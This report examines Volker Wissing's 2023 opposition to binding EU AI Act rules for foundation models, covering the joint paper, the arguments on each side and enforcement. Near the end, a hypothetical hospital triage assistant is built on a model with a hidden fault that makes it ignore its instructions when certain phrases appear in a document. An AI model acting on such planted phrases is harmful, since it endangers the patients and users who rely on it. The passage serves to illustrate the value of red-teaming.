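# Volker Wissing's opposition to binding foundation-model rules in the EU AI Act

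## Volker Wissing, the AI Act and the deadlock of November 2023

Volker Wissing was Germany's Federal Minister for Digital and Transport from December 2021 to May 2025. In November 2023, when the European Union was close to finishing the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, he publicly backed a proposal by Germany, France and Italy on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The three governments wanted to leave these models to codes of conduct, at first without sanctions, while the European Parliament wanted binding rules. Wissing then resisted the compromise that the EU institutions reached in December. Table.Media's *AI Act* reported on 30 January 2024 that he had given up his opposition.

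Wissing worked as a judge before entering politics. He joined the Free Democratic Party (FDP), Germany's pro-business liberal party, in 1998, sat in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, from 2004 to 2013, and was economy and transport minister of the state of Rhineland-Palatinate from 2016 to 2021. In December 2021 he joined the cabinet of Chancellor Olaf Scholz, who led a coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and FDP. When the FDP left the coalition in November 2024, Wissing quit the party, kept his post and also took over the justice ministry, holding both offices until 6 May 2025. In 2023, however, the justice minister was Marco Buschmann, also of the FDP, which matters for establishing who made German policy on the AI Act.

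### Models, applications and the road to the trilogue

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The final law uses the term "general-purpose AI model". An application is a product or service that uses a model for a particular purpose, such as sorting job applicants. Euractiv, in *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models*, illustrated the difference with ChatGPT, the system that people use, and GPT-4, the OpenAI model it runs on.

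A rule for applications binds the firm that sells hiring software, for example, while a rule for models binds the developer of the underlying model, whatever other firms later do with it. These are often different companies, and in 2023 they were often on different continents.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, well before ChatGPT existed, as Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) recounts. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled its position on 6 December 2022. According to a July 2023 motion by the Christian Democratic CDU/CSU, Germany's main opposition group, this position largely kept generative AI out of the law and called for the Commission to carry out an impact assessment and a consultation first (Bundestag, *Europäische KI-Verordnung*, 2023). The motion adds that Germany agreed to the text only with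 a declaration reserving the right to seek further changes. Public excitement over ChatGPT followed, and on 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a version that included rules for foundation models directly in the text.

Parliament and the Council entered the final negotiation, known as the trilogue, with very different texts on foundation models. A trilogue is a closed procedure in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle the wording of an EU law. The country that holds the rotating Council presidency negotiates for the member states, and in the second half of 2023 this was Spain. Franziska Brantner, a parliamentary state secretary (a junior minister) in the German economy ministry, told the Bundestag's digital committee on 13 December 2023 that the presidency obtains a mandate from the other governments, negotiates on that basis, and checks back with them afterwards,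 according to the minutes of the meeting, the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung* (2023).

A single government therefore has two good chances to change a law at this late stage. It can object while the presidency is collecting its mandate, which was the subject of the quarrel in November 2023. It can also withhold its vote when the Council decides on the finished text, which was the issue when Wissing resisted in January 2024.

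### The breakdown and the joint paper

During the autumn, Parliament and the Spanish presidency had been moving towards tiered duties for foundation models, which some governments did not want. On 30 October the economy ministers of Italy, Germany and France met in Rome and asked for an "innovation-friendly" law, as AFP reported in *Italy, France, Germany back 'innovation-friendly' approach to AI* (2023).

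By 8 November the German position had evidently hardened. The Bundestag's digital committee was debating a motion by the Left party to class all foundation models as high-risk, and speakers for the CDU/CSU, the Greens and the FDP rejected the idea, according to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023). The FDP's Maximilian Funke-Kaiser thanked the government for addressing foundation models in the German position and added that Europe should not over-regulate them. He directed his thanks to Anna Christmann, who was there for the economy ministry, and did not mention Wissing, his party colleague.

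The talks broke down that week, though accounts differ slightly on the day. Tech Policy Press's *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk* places the setback on Thursday 9 November, at a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working group where some governments opposed any regulation of foundation models. It adds that Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early, but Parliament has no seat in a Council working group. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reports that Parliament's side walked out together on Friday 10 November, during a technical trilogue on foundation models, because the Spanish presidency had no clear negotiating mandate. Most likely, governments objected on the Thursday, which left Spain with no clear position to offer on the Friday.

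Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member of the European Parliament Axel Voss, was among those who walked out. A few days later, in *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, he told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that on the Friday he would have given the law a chance of "maybe 0% or 10%". IAPP named France and Germany as the leaders of the resistance. They argued that the rules would hurt home-grown companies such as the French start-up Mistral.

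After the talks broke down, Germany, France and Italy circulated a joint paper on Saturday 18 November, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. The paper proposed "mandatory self-regulation" for foundation models and argued that the law should regulate the application of AI rather than the technology itself. Agence Europe called this a U-turn, but also noted that the three countries had been distancing themselves from the Spanish approach for some weeks. The three governments were putting in writing an objection that had already stopped the talks. The paper came in time to influence the negotiating mandate, since member states were due to discuss foundation models on 21 November, ahead of the trilogue on 6 December.

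### Who decided Germany's position

Wissing welcomed the paper at once. In *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*, Reuters quoted him as very pleased with the agreement and reported that the economy ministry was in charge of the topic together with the digital ministry. The report gave the impression that Wissing was one of the two ministers responsible.

Volker Wissing, the digital minister, did not formally lead Germany's work on the AI Act. In German government practice, one or sometimes two ministries lead on a subject, preparing the position and coordinating it with the others. For the AI Act, these were the economy and justice ministries. According to an earlier government answer cited by the CDU/CSU, the two jointly led the negotiations in the EU's bodies until their conclusion, on the basis of an organisational decree that Scholz issued on 8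 December 2021, the day his government took office. The digital ministry was to present the ministries' agreed position in the Telecommunications Council, the meeting of national ministers that dealt with the AI Act. In September 2024, the government replied to the CDU/CSU that the economy and justice ministries were still jointly in charge (Bundestag, *Nationale Umsetzung des AI Act in Deutschland*, 2024).

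Reuters' mistake is easy to understand, because German politicians also confused the ministries' roles. In its motion of July 2023, the CDU/CSU first correctly described the economy and justice ministries as joint leads, then claimed that the digital ministry was meant to conduct the actual negotiations in Brussels, and some paragraphs later listed all three as lead ministries. Its members had twice sent Wissing urgent letters about the AI Act. The motion is a partisan document meant to show a government at odds with itself, but it suggests that even specialists in the Bundestag saw the digital minister as the natural person to contact.

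Robert Habeck of the Greens ran the economy ministry and Buschmann of the FDP ran the justice ministry, so Wissing's party shared the lead on the AI Act even though he did not. He may have had some influence through the party, but nobody in the committee described it.

The best evidence on the joint paper's origin is the Bundestag minutes of 13 December 2023, five days after the EU institutions had reached their provisional deal. Reinhard Brandl of the CDU/CSU asked who had written the paper, and Brantner answered that France, Germany and Italy had. When he asked which ministry, she said the idea of a joint position had started at the three economy ministers' meeting in Rome and that it had then been a common process within the German government. The joint press release, Ministero delle Imprese e del Made in Italy's *Italy, Germany and France agree on strengthening their cooperation on Artificial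 Intelligence*, lists the ministers in Rome as Adolfo Urso for Italy, Bruno Le Maire for France and Habeck for Germany.

Klaus Meyer-Cabri, a head of department in the justice ministry, went further than Brantner. He told the committee that the paper belonged to the whole German government and that no single ministry had written it and then taken it to Paris and Rome. The three countries, he said, had passed it to the Spanish presidency as a basis for the talks on the mandate. Neither official said who drafted it, but the initiative came from the economy ministers, and the German ministries, presumably including Wissing's, approved the result.

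### Brandl's charge and Wissing's answer

Wissing appeared before the same committee that afternoon, after the session on the AI Act. Brandl complained to him about how the government divided up digital policy. He said the committee had just discussed the AI Act with the economy and justice ministries, and the digital ministry and its minister had played no role in it. Brandl said he agreed with the position Wissing had taken in the press and found it very congenial. But he did not have the impression that it had entered the negotiations in any form, and the officials who had just spoken had not mentioned it.

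That last point was not quite right. Barbara Benkstein of the right-wing AfD had reminded the officials of Wissing's remark before the final trilogue that a failure of the AI Act would be less dramatic and that the important thing was to get it right. Brantner replied that Wissing was of course right about needing a good result. Meyer-Cabri said that Wissing had formulated this standard for the whole government and that it still applied. However, both said this only when asked, and they endorsed a fairly general test for the outcome, not Wissing's view of foundation models in particular.

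Wissing rejected the charge. He told Brandl that the AI Act was an especially poor example because he and his ministry had played an important role in it. He said he had represented the government on AI in the G7 and the G20, and had personally proposed that the G7 digital ministers draw up a code of conduct for AI developers, partly to prepare for the deliberations on the AI Act. He added that Germany had presented a clear, unified position at the Telecommunications Council the previous week.

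These claims fit what else is known. The government had given his ministry the task of presenting the German position in the Telecommunications Council. The claim about the G7 matters more, because the three governments tied their proposed code of conduct to the principles that the G7 had agreed, as Agence Europe reported. If Wissing did start the G7 code, he helped to supply the model for the joint paper, but the only evidence of his personal role is his own account. None of his examples concerns Germany's decision to oppose binding rules for foundation models, which was the subject of Brandl's doubt.

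The "one clear voice" also calls for some caution. Wissing told the committee that the law should as far as possible regulate the application and not the technology, and he declined to judge the December deal before he had seen the text. Brantner, in the earlier session, said that Germany had never wanted to exclude foundation models from the regulation altogether, only to rely mainly on codes of practice for the smaller ones, and she was already cautiously positive about the deal. The two positions are compatible on paper but plainly differ in emphasis, and Wissing's interviews are not a reliable guide to what the lead ministries were asking for in Brussels.

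Brandl was therefore right about the formal lead and the origin of the joint paper, but he went too far if he meant that Wissing did not matter. Wissing was the most prominent German advocate of a position that other ministries had worked out with his agreement. He could also delay agreement within the government. In January 2024, Table.Media reported, the German government could agree on a common line on the finished compromise only after Wissing dropped his objections.

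## Wissing's case for regulating applications and not models

On 13 December 2023 Wissing told the digital committee that AI needed regulation, but intelligent regulation, and that it was right to look for a European solution, according to the Bundestag minutes. Eight months earlier, in Block and Uhlenbroich's *WISSING-Interview* (2023) in the newspaper Bild am Sonntag, he had called for a European legal framework before it was too late and said that this must not take years again. He wanted the framework to cover the use of AI and to permit only uses that respect values such as democracy, transparency and neutrality.

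By December, Wissing was no longer in a hurry. Before a meeting with his EU counterparts in Brussels, most likely the Telecommunications Council of 5 December, he said that "precision and international coordination take precedence over speed", according to Aussiedlerbote's *Wissing on the regulation of AI*, a repost of a Stern report. Parliament had meanwhile added rules for foundation models to the draft, which probably explains the change. Wissing wanted a quick law on uses of AI, but he would rather wait than accept one that also covered models.

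Wissing had four arguments for regulating applications and not models: that risk depends on use, that fixed rules soon become outdated when a technology changes quickly, that developers will avoid the most strictly regulated market, and that security risks call for an international code. He made them piecemeal, in interviews, speeches and committee answers, and on some points his allies explained the reasoning more fully than he did.

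### Risk depends on the use

In November Wissing told Reuters that "we need to regulate the applications and not the technology" to compete with the world's best in AI. A few days later, at the German government's digital summit in Jena, he said regulation should distinguish between AI in critical infrastructure, AI in services such as telephone hotlines, and uses such as facial recognition or discrimination by physical characteristics, for which he mentioned a ban. The account of his Jena remarks comes from Aussiedlerbote's *Wissing warns Europe against too much AI regulation*, a repost of a report by the broadcaster ntv.

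The same foundation model might answer calls for a parcel service and help run a power grid. A mistake on the hotline wastes a few minutes of a customer's time, while a mistake in the grid could leave a city without electricity. A law on applications can impose strict duties on the company that supplies the grid and light ones on the parcel service, but a law on the model has to set one level of strictness for both, which will tend to be too lax for the grid or too strict for the hotline. The Commission had designed the AI Act in 2021 so that duties grow with the risk of the application, so Wissing could present himself as defending the original plan.

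The argument also had support outside the FDP. In Jena, Habeck, the Green economy minister, compared AI to electricity, which people can use to build electric chairs or to run medical devices. He also warned against rules so restrictive that only Elon Musk would be left, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Controversy at digital summit on AI*.

Ralf Wintergerst, president of Germany's digital industry association Bitkom, gave another reason not to regulate model developers. In Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), a press statement of 23 November, he argued that a developer can neither foresee nor fully prevent the effects of the applications that others build on its model. On the eve of the final trilogue, he went further in Bitkom's *Europa vor entscheidender Weichenstellung bei Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2023), arguing that developers cannot effectively assess or reduce the risks because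 they cannot foresee the many uses of their models.

Wissing's argument seems right where the harm depends on the setting. The firm selling hiring software, for example, is better placed than the model's developer to check how the software treats applicants. The argument is weaker for dangers that a developer can test for before anyone builds on the model, such as the model helping users carry out cyberattacks. The three governments evidently thought some such testing was possible, since their joint paper, which Bitkom supported, mentioned tests for bias and security among the things a developer might report.

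### Rules that soon stop fitting

Wissing's main argument in the committee was the speed of AI development. He said he was very worried that nobody could really judge the reach of rules that covered the technology itself. He argued that AI could develop so fast that Europe might soon have rules that did not fit, and that development might then move elsewhere.

The worry is that lawmakers understand the harms of AI applications better than they understand the models behind them. They have long experience with discrimination in hiring and unsafe medical devices, and they can describe what they want to prevent even if the software changes. In late 2023 they had about a year's experience with ChatGPT and similar systems, so anyone writing detailed duties for the underlying models had to guess which features would still matter some years later.

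The history of the AI Act lends this some support, since the arrival of ChatGPT led lawmakers to rework the text during the legislative procedure. Changing the law after its adoption would mean going through Parliament and the Council again. Brantner, the state secretary in the economy ministry, told the committee that codes of practice would hopefully be easier to develop further than statutory requirements, and that this was partly why the government had pushed for them. Meyer-Cabri of the justice ministry also defended self-regulation for models, arguing that this area was especially dynamic. Wissing and the two lead ministries were close on this point.

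Wissing qualified the argument, asking the EU only to avoid regulating the technology "as far as possible". The argument is a good one against writing technical detail into a statute, but weaker against a general legal duty whose details are set out in a code that experts can revise. Wissing did not discuss that option in the committee.

### The most strictly regulated market

In Jena, Wissing warned Europe against signalling that "we want to become the most strictly regulated market". He said the technology would then move elsewhere and be developed in parts of the world with completely different or lower standards. At the AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November, he had similarly said that there must be no competition for the strictest regulation because it would do massive economic damage. The AfD quoted that remark from the Süddeutsche Zeitung in a parliamentary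 question, which appears in the German government's *Internationaler Gipfel und Deklaration zu Künstlicher Intelligenz in Bletchley Park*.

Wissing was comparing markets. A developer choosing where to work weighs Europe's rules against those in America or Asia, so the same rule does less damage if other countries have it too. In a podcast with Wintergerst, he opposed both a race to regulate and a race to deregulate, according to Bitkom's *Digitalminister Wissing* (2023).

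Wissing's concern for industry stemmed from a concern about dependence. He told Wintergerst that Europe had to master AI itself and not merely import it, and recalled how the supply of medicines had suffered during the pandemic. He had made the same argument in the April interview about Italy's action against ChatGPT. If every European country followed Italy, he said, nobody would develop AI applications in Europe, and people would use Chinese and American systems because they would not want to go without AI. Strict rules might therefore defeat their own purpose, because Europeans would still use AI but other countries would have shaped it.

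Wissing offered little evidence for the prediction. He gave the committee no example of a developer that had left Europe or threatened to. His party colleague Funke-Kaiser cited an estimate that Germany's output would grow by 330 billion euros if half of its companies used AI. Wissing took up the figure, but it concerns the use of AI and is not evidence of where developers settle.

Brandl of the CDU/CSU had offered more relevant numbers on 15 November, when he told the committee that 73 percent of large models were in the United States and 15 percent came from China, according to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023). These figures support the fear of dependence and are hard to reconcile with Wissing's claim in April that Germany was among the leaders in developing AI. However, the gap had opened before the EU had any specific rules for foundation models, so such rules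 cannot have caused it and could at most have made it harder to close.

### Security risks and the G7 code of conduct

Wissing accepted that AI creates security risks, but he wanted an international answer to them. He told the committee that the code of conduct for AI developers drawn up by the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, was the right approach because it would create a level playing field and because governments could control the security risks well only at the global level. A strict European rule does little about a dangerous model that people develop and use elsewhere, but it burdens developers in Europe. Daniela Kluckert, a parliamentary state secretary in Wissing's ministry, had likewise argued on 15 November that governments needed to coordinate because they had to regulate AI while preventing a regulatory race.

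Wissing's support for the G7 code is in some tension with the idea that risk depends on use, because the code addresses developers. In their statement of 7 September 2023, the G7 digital ministers committed to a code for organisations developing advanced AI, including foundation models, and called it one of the most urgent priorities for global society. Their draft principles included safety measures before a system reaches the market, public reports on its abilities and limits, and protection against cyberattacks and insiders. Wissing could hardly have supported this if he thought models carried no risks of their own. All his statements together best fit the view that some risks arise in the model, but that an international code should deal with them while binding law concentrates on uses.

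The code was voluntary. In their G7 statement of 1 December 2023, the ministers described it as a non-exhaustive list of actions and recommendations and called on developers to commit to it. They planned to publish a list of organisations that did so and to develop proposals for monitoring tools. So when Wissing recommended the code to the committee twelve days later, the G7 still had no agreed way to check whether a company followed it.

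Wissing told the committee that he had proposed the code. The G7's digital ministers met in Japan on 29 and 30 April 2023 and agreed to convene discussions on generative AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Action Plan for promoting global interoperability between tools for trustworthy AI*. The South China Morning Post quoted their declaration on the need to "take stock" of the technology's opportunities and challenges. The commitment to develop a code came later, at the online meeting on 7 September, and the G7's leaders welcomed the finished text on 30 October.

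Wissing's claim is plausible, but the G7 documents do not confirm it. He could have made his proposal in April or in the months that followed. Neither the September nor the December statement names a minister or a country as the source of the idea, but joint statements of this kind rarely do, so the omission is weak evidence either way. He was certainly involved. At Bletchley Park he discussed the G7 process and the AI Act with Nick Clegg, then Meta's president for global affairs, and international AI governance with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The German government said the talks led to no joint measures.

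Wissing described the G7 code as preparation for the AI Act, but the G7 ministers expected countries to apply the principles in different ways, through legal frameworks, voluntary commitments or both. A government could support the code and binding European rules at the same time. Germany, France and Italy made a separate choice when they proposed to rely on codes for foundation models.

### Mission KI

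Wissing also favoured voluntary measures in his domestic programme. His ministry's Mission KI scheme ("KI" is German for "AI") was meant to encourage trustworthy, marketable AI applications. He told the committee that its aims were to connect data spaces across industries so that companies could share and use more data, draw up a funding plan for AI innovations, and develop test standards for a voluntary quality label for AI applications.

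A firm could have its product tested for such a label and show customers the result, but it could also sell the product without one. Wissing also wanted the state to build up its own ability to evaluate AI. He worried too that Germany's small and medium-sized companies would recognise the importance of AI too slowly, and he hoped the programme would help them adopt it.

The label fits his general position because it is voluntary and covers applications. It was not a substitute for rules on foundation models, and it was not yet in use in December 2023. Wissing said that his ministry was still setting up the project, with sites planned in Berlin and in Kaiserslautern, where the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence is based.

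### How the joint paper would have worked

Italy, France and Germany turned these ideas into a procedure in their joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. They accepted the need for a comprehensive law on AI systems. They distinguished models from general-purpose AI systems, which people can use for specific applications, and wrote that regulating the systems seemed more in line with the risk-based approach. Presumably, the law would then have covered ChatGPT, a system, and a code of conduct would have covered GPT-4, a model.

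The governments opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and wanted "in the meantime" to build on mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct. The wording suggests a provisional arrangement more than a permanent exemption. The codes could follow the G7 principles and the approach of Article 69 of the draft AI Act, which dealt with voluntary codes of conduct. They were meant to get information to the firms building on a model and to secure the model against abuse.

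The governments also rejected a two-tier approach, which would have placed basic duties on all foundation models and further duties on the most powerful ones. They gave no specific reason. Bitkom objected in its statement of 23 November that a tiered system would classify models by size, which it did not consider a measure of risk.

The procedure began with the model card. A developer would have to draw one up for each foundation model and make it available, with the information needed to understand how the model works, what it can do and where its limits lie. The governments gave examples from existing industry practice:

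- the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model acquires in training;
- the intended use and potential limitations;
- the results of studies on bias;
- red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

These were only examples, and developers' best practice was to guide what the cards contained. The cards had to address "some level of transparency and security", but the governments set no safety standard that models had to meet. Under this wording, a developer whose model had tested badly could apparently comply by publishing the results.

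An AI governance body could then help develop guidelines and check how developers applied the model cards. Companies would have an easy way to report a developer's breach of the code to this body, which should make any suspected violation public. The scheme would have depended heavily on the firms that build on a model, because they are likely to notice when its card is wrong. But these firms also depend on the developer for access, so they might have hesitated to complain.

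Bad publicity would have been the main pressure on developers at first, because the governments wanted no sanctions initially. Sanctions could follow only after an observation period of unspecified length, and only if observers had repeatedly reported transparency breaches that developers failed to correct. An analysis of the failures and an impact assessment would also have to come first. As the text was written, a developer who published an accurate model card but neglected security would not have triggered this process.

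The model card was therefore the only compulsory element for developers. Checks by a governance body, later sanctions and the use of European technical standards were possibilities. The governments described the reporting channel and the publication of suspected breaches more firmly, as parts of the system, but did not require companies to report anything.

On 5 December, Bitkom argued that mandatory self-regulation did not mean an absence of rules and that the code should contain as many of the requirements as possible. Companies, researchers, associations and civil society would jointly write standards, for instance on technical documentation, ethics and safety. This made the plan sound more ambitious than the joint paper, which would have allowed such a code but did not require one.

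Wissing described the joint paper to Reuters as an agreement to limit only the use of AI, although it also placed a duty on every developer of a foundation model. Christmann of the economy ministry had described the German aim more accurately on 15 November, three days before the paper, when she told the committee that the government wanted to separate the application of models from their development and wanted transparency rules for development.

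## The case for binding rules on foundation models

Parliament and many critics of the joint paper wanted to keep the AI Act's rules for applications and add duties for the developers of foundation models. A few companies make models that thousands of other firms build on, so a single fault can turn up in hospitals and banks at the same time. The developer knows most about the model and is usually the only one who can change it. If the law lets the developer skip safety tests or keep the results to itself, its customers have to manage a risk they cannot see.

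### Parliament's text and the Spanish tiers

According to Heise's *Business Leaders Sound the Alarm*, the text that Parliament adopted in June 2023 required developers to check their models for foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, and to reduce those risks. Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre for foundation models, listed the disclosure duties in the same text. Developers had to describe a model's abilities, limits and foreseeable risks, explain what they had done about each risk, and say why they could not reduce any that remained. They also had to report the computing power used in training and the model's results on standard tests. The German AI Association (2023) noted that these duties applied to all developers of foundation models.

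*Compromise Proposal on GPAI* (2023), an April draft apparently from Parliament's negotiations, argues that firms building on a model are in a weak position because they have no control over its development, so the law should ensure a "fair sharing of responsibilities".

In October the Spanish presidency sought a compromise between Parliament and the governments. Its first plan had three tiers, according to the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). One covered general-purpose systems "at scale", as a lobbying paper by Google (2023) shows. The other two covered the models themselves, with transparency duties for all and further duties for "very capable" or "high-impact" models.

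The upper tier required red-teaming before release and an outside audit afterwards for bias and security problems in the model and its data, according to Verfassungsblog. On 7 November Spain added an enforcement plan. Under it, only the European Commission could investigate and enforce some of these duties, on its own initiative or after a complaint, and it could require a developer to give it access to the model, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). Digital Watch's *EU Council’s Spanish presidency proposes governance framework for AI foundation models* adds that the Commission could delegate audits to independent auditors or vetted red-teamers.

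Spain had trouble saying which models belonged in the upper tier. Philipp Hacker, a law professor who declared that he had advised both Parliament and the German government, told a Science Media Center briefing on 7 December that Spain had originally planned a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training. He said GPT-4 would probably have fallen below it, and he preferred 10²⁴. Digital Watch, however, gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that the plan would cover. DigitalEurope (2023), a trade association, objected in a joint letter that nobody could measure whether a model was "high-impact", and Google warned against using size as a stand-in for risk. Stanford CRFM proposed counting users and dependent applications instead and letting a new EU office adjust the threshold. The objection to size is fair, but it concerns where to draw the line rather than whether developers should have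 duties.

### The protests of late November

The joint conference of Germany's federal and state data protection authorities opposed the plan to exempt foundation models from the law and leave them to self-regulation. Table.Media reported on 30 November that the authorities expected legal uncertainty, which would unsettle citizens and companies. Their argument was awkward for Wissing because it concerned business as well as rights. Fabian Mehring, Bavaria's digital minister, also said companies needed legal clarity, and accused the German government of reopening existing agreements at a fatal moment, according to the Bavarian State Government's *Vor der EU-Entscheidung zu KI* (2023). However, Mehring did not want strict rules, and warned against over-regulation in the same statement.

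In a letter on 28 November, AI experts warned the German government that people would regard a weakened or failed AI Act as a "historic failure" if it no longer covered foundation models, Verfassungsblog reports. Computable, a Dutch trade publication, described the experts as an international group of leading scientists and noted that smaller countries such as the Netherlands also wanted proportionate duties for developers.

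In a separate letter of 26 November to Emmanuel Macron, Giorgia Meloni and Olaf Scholz, Atomium, a European science and democracy organisation, argued that companies regulating themselves might put profit before public safety. Davies (2023) reported the letter in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* and also cited a YouGov poll in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, in which more than 80 percent of 1,000 respondents wanted the companies that create models to be liable for damage. The poll is only modest evidence of public support for binding rules, because it came from ControlAI, a group campaigning against the exemption, and concerned liability for damage rather than duties before release.

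Jascha Bareis, a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, made the broadest criticism of the joint paper in his Verfassungsblog article of 5 December. He argued that it moved the costs of compliance and liability from the biggest AI companies to the thousands of public agencies and smaller firms that use their models. He also considered foundation models high-risk in themselves and wanted them regulated before they entered society. He had campaigned on the issue too, asking fellow researchers in *Help against watering down the AI act!* to sign a petition, apparently the experts' letter.

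### Does risk arise in the model or only in its use?

At the same briefing as Hacker, Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, compared foundation models to clay. The supplier knows people will make vases and ashtrays from the clay, so it must make sure the clay is not poisonous. The potter and the buyer have duties too. Catelijne Muller told the Bundestag in May 2023 that as more uses come to depend on fewer, more general models, one source of error can have wide effects (Muller).

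Wissing's side replied that nobody can judge a tool without knowing its use. Slides by the law professor Schwartmann (2023) illustrate this position with a hammer, whose maker is not responsible if somebody commits murder with it. The comparison works for deliberate misuse of a sound product, but it does not excuse a manufacturer whose hammer has a loose head, which is closer to what Wachter had in mind.

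There is better support for Wissing in work from Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (Mock, Schmidt et al., 2024) explains that an application's purpose determines how reliable or fair it has to be. Software that recognises pedestrians for a self-driving car must meet a higher standard than software that recommends purchases. Developers also cannot list in advance all the inputs a general model might receive, so they have to rely on broad benchmarks instead of targeted tests. But Mock and colleagues want separate answers on whether the model is trustworthy and whether the application does its job, rather than a test of the application alone.

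Bitkom had argued that developers cannot assess the risks because the models have too many possible uses. Wachter thought this odd, since a technology with so many uses that nobody can estimate the danger would be high-risk by definition. Uncertainty about a danger does not make it large, so Wachter's claim goes too far. But even if developers cannot assess every use, they should still look for abilities that would be dangerous in almost any setting. Hacker named help with malware and with biological or chemical weapons, and he thought that models below the most capable ones could pose such risks too.

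If a model can give such help, it can do so before anyone builds an application on it. Some risks can therefore arise in the model itself, and a law that covers only applications does little to control them. If Hacker was also right about the less powerful models, that supports safety duties for every developer, as in Parliament's text, and not just for those in Spain's upper tier.

### Who can best find and fix a fault?

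Wachter asked her listeners to imagine a mountain spring contaminated with lead. Cleaning up the spring makes more sense than forcing every household to install a filter, though she wanted both. Firms that build on a model are like the households, because they can filter its answers or switch to another model but usually cannot retrain it.

They are also badly placed to find the fault. Wachter compared red-teaming through a model's public interface to questioning the doorman of a house without being allowed inside. A tester can ask the model how to build a bomb and learn something from the answer, but cannot search the model systematically. She and Hacker therefore wanted independent researchers to have deeper access, and Hacker added that the law would have to protect trade secrets.

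DigitalEurope proposed letting companies share information and divide the responsibilities among themselves. A hospital supplier could then require certain tests in its contract. But Stanford CRFM observed that developers often have more bargaining power and can shape these contracts. Mock and colleagues expected proper checks of the model itself only under pressure from regulators or the market, and a small firm can rarely apply that pressure. This may be why the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller digital companies, favoured requirements for foundation models, while large developers in DigitalEurope opposed the tiers.

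Wissing feared that strict rules would drive developers away, so the cost of compliance matters. Hacker cited a study by The Future Society, a think tank, which estimated that a model trained with at least 10²⁴ operations cost about 60 million euros to develop and that complying with Parliament's proposal would add about one percent, or some 600,000 euros. Hacker thought that Aleph Alpha, a German developer, and Mistral could afford this. Stanford CRFM likewise judged most of the disclosures cheap, because developers already had the information, but it left out legal fees and could not estimate costs for the upper tier. These estimates suggest that developers were unlikely to leave over compliance costs, although they largely leave out delays and legal uncertainty. Bareis added that the United States had just ordered developers to report their red-team safety tests, which weakened the fear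 that Europe would be alone in imposing rules.

Developers are generally better able to deal with faults in the model itself, while firms that build on it are better able to deal with faults that appear only in a particular setting. This favours sharing duties between them over Wissing's preference for applying binding law mainly to applications.

### Is a duty without sanctions a duty?

Bareis asked how a rule could be mandatory without enforcement or sanctions. Hacker made the same point by citing Elon Musk, who chose to withdraw from self-regulation at Twitter, and the authorities had no means of stopping him.

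Bareis and Hacker both overstated the weakness of the joint paper. Bareis wrote that it provided no outside check and no sanctions, but the three governments had left both possible. Hacker's example applies better to a voluntary code than to the model card, which was to be compulsory. Still, the main pressure at first was bad publicity, which might worry a company with many business customers but is a weak threat to a developer whose customers have no alternative.

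The best defence of the delay was that governments did not yet know which duties would work. Brantner had argued that codes were easier to develop further than statutes, and an observation period would have given governments time to learn. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, disagreed. Meyer (2023) reports in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that Voss said even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which Parliament was already asking for. If both sides agreed on the content of the rules, there was less reason to withhold sanctions.

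Binding rules have a similar weakness, however, because an authority can use its legal powers only if somebody finds a breach. Wachter pointed out that developers would certify their own compliance with much of the AI Act, against standards written mainly by industry. Only two civil society organisations took part in writing the standards, and neither had a vote. She therefore supported Parliament's proposal to let citizens complain.

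### A hypothetical case: the triage assistant

Suppose a small firm uses another company's foundation model to build an assistant that helps a hospital decide which emergency patients to treat first. The model has a hidden fault that can make it ignore its instructions when a document contains certain phrases. A referral letter happens to contain one of them, and the assistant rates a patient with a heart attack as not urgent.

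Under both plans, the small firm would have to test the assistant, which would presumably count as a high-risk application. The plans differ in what the model's developer would have to do.

| | Joint paper | Two-tier proposal, lower tier | Two-tier proposal, upper tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Testing the model** | The developer may report tests, but no set standard applies | No red-teaming duty | The developer red-teams before release, and outsiders audit later |
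| **Disclosure** | The developer publishes a model card | The developer meets binding transparency duties | The developer meets the same duties and further ones |
| **Answering to authorities for the model** | Publicity first, sanctions possible later | The Commission can investigate, demand access to the model and enforce certain duties | The Commission has the same powers and must also use adversarial tests |

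Red-teamers try to manipulate a model in just this way, so the upper tier would offer the best chance of finding the fault before it reached the hospital. If the model fell in the lower tier, the patient would be hardly safer than under the joint paper, because a developer cannot disclose a fault it has not found. The two-tier proposal's advantage in this example therefore depends heavily on the threshold.

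Wissing's approach would work fairly well for a different kind of fault, provided that the developer agreed to fix the model. If the model misjudged patients who described chest pain in a local dialect, the small firm could find this by testing with the hospital's own cases, whereas the developer might never think to check for it.

If foundation models had been exempt, a small firm using one would have had enforceable safety duties under the AI Act from the start, while the model's developer would not. ControlAI's *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* went further and argued that an exemption would have left small firms entirely liable for harm caused by the models they used. That claim is too strong, because compensation for anyone harmed would have depended largely on liability law and on the contract between the small firm and the developer.

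### The lobbying claims

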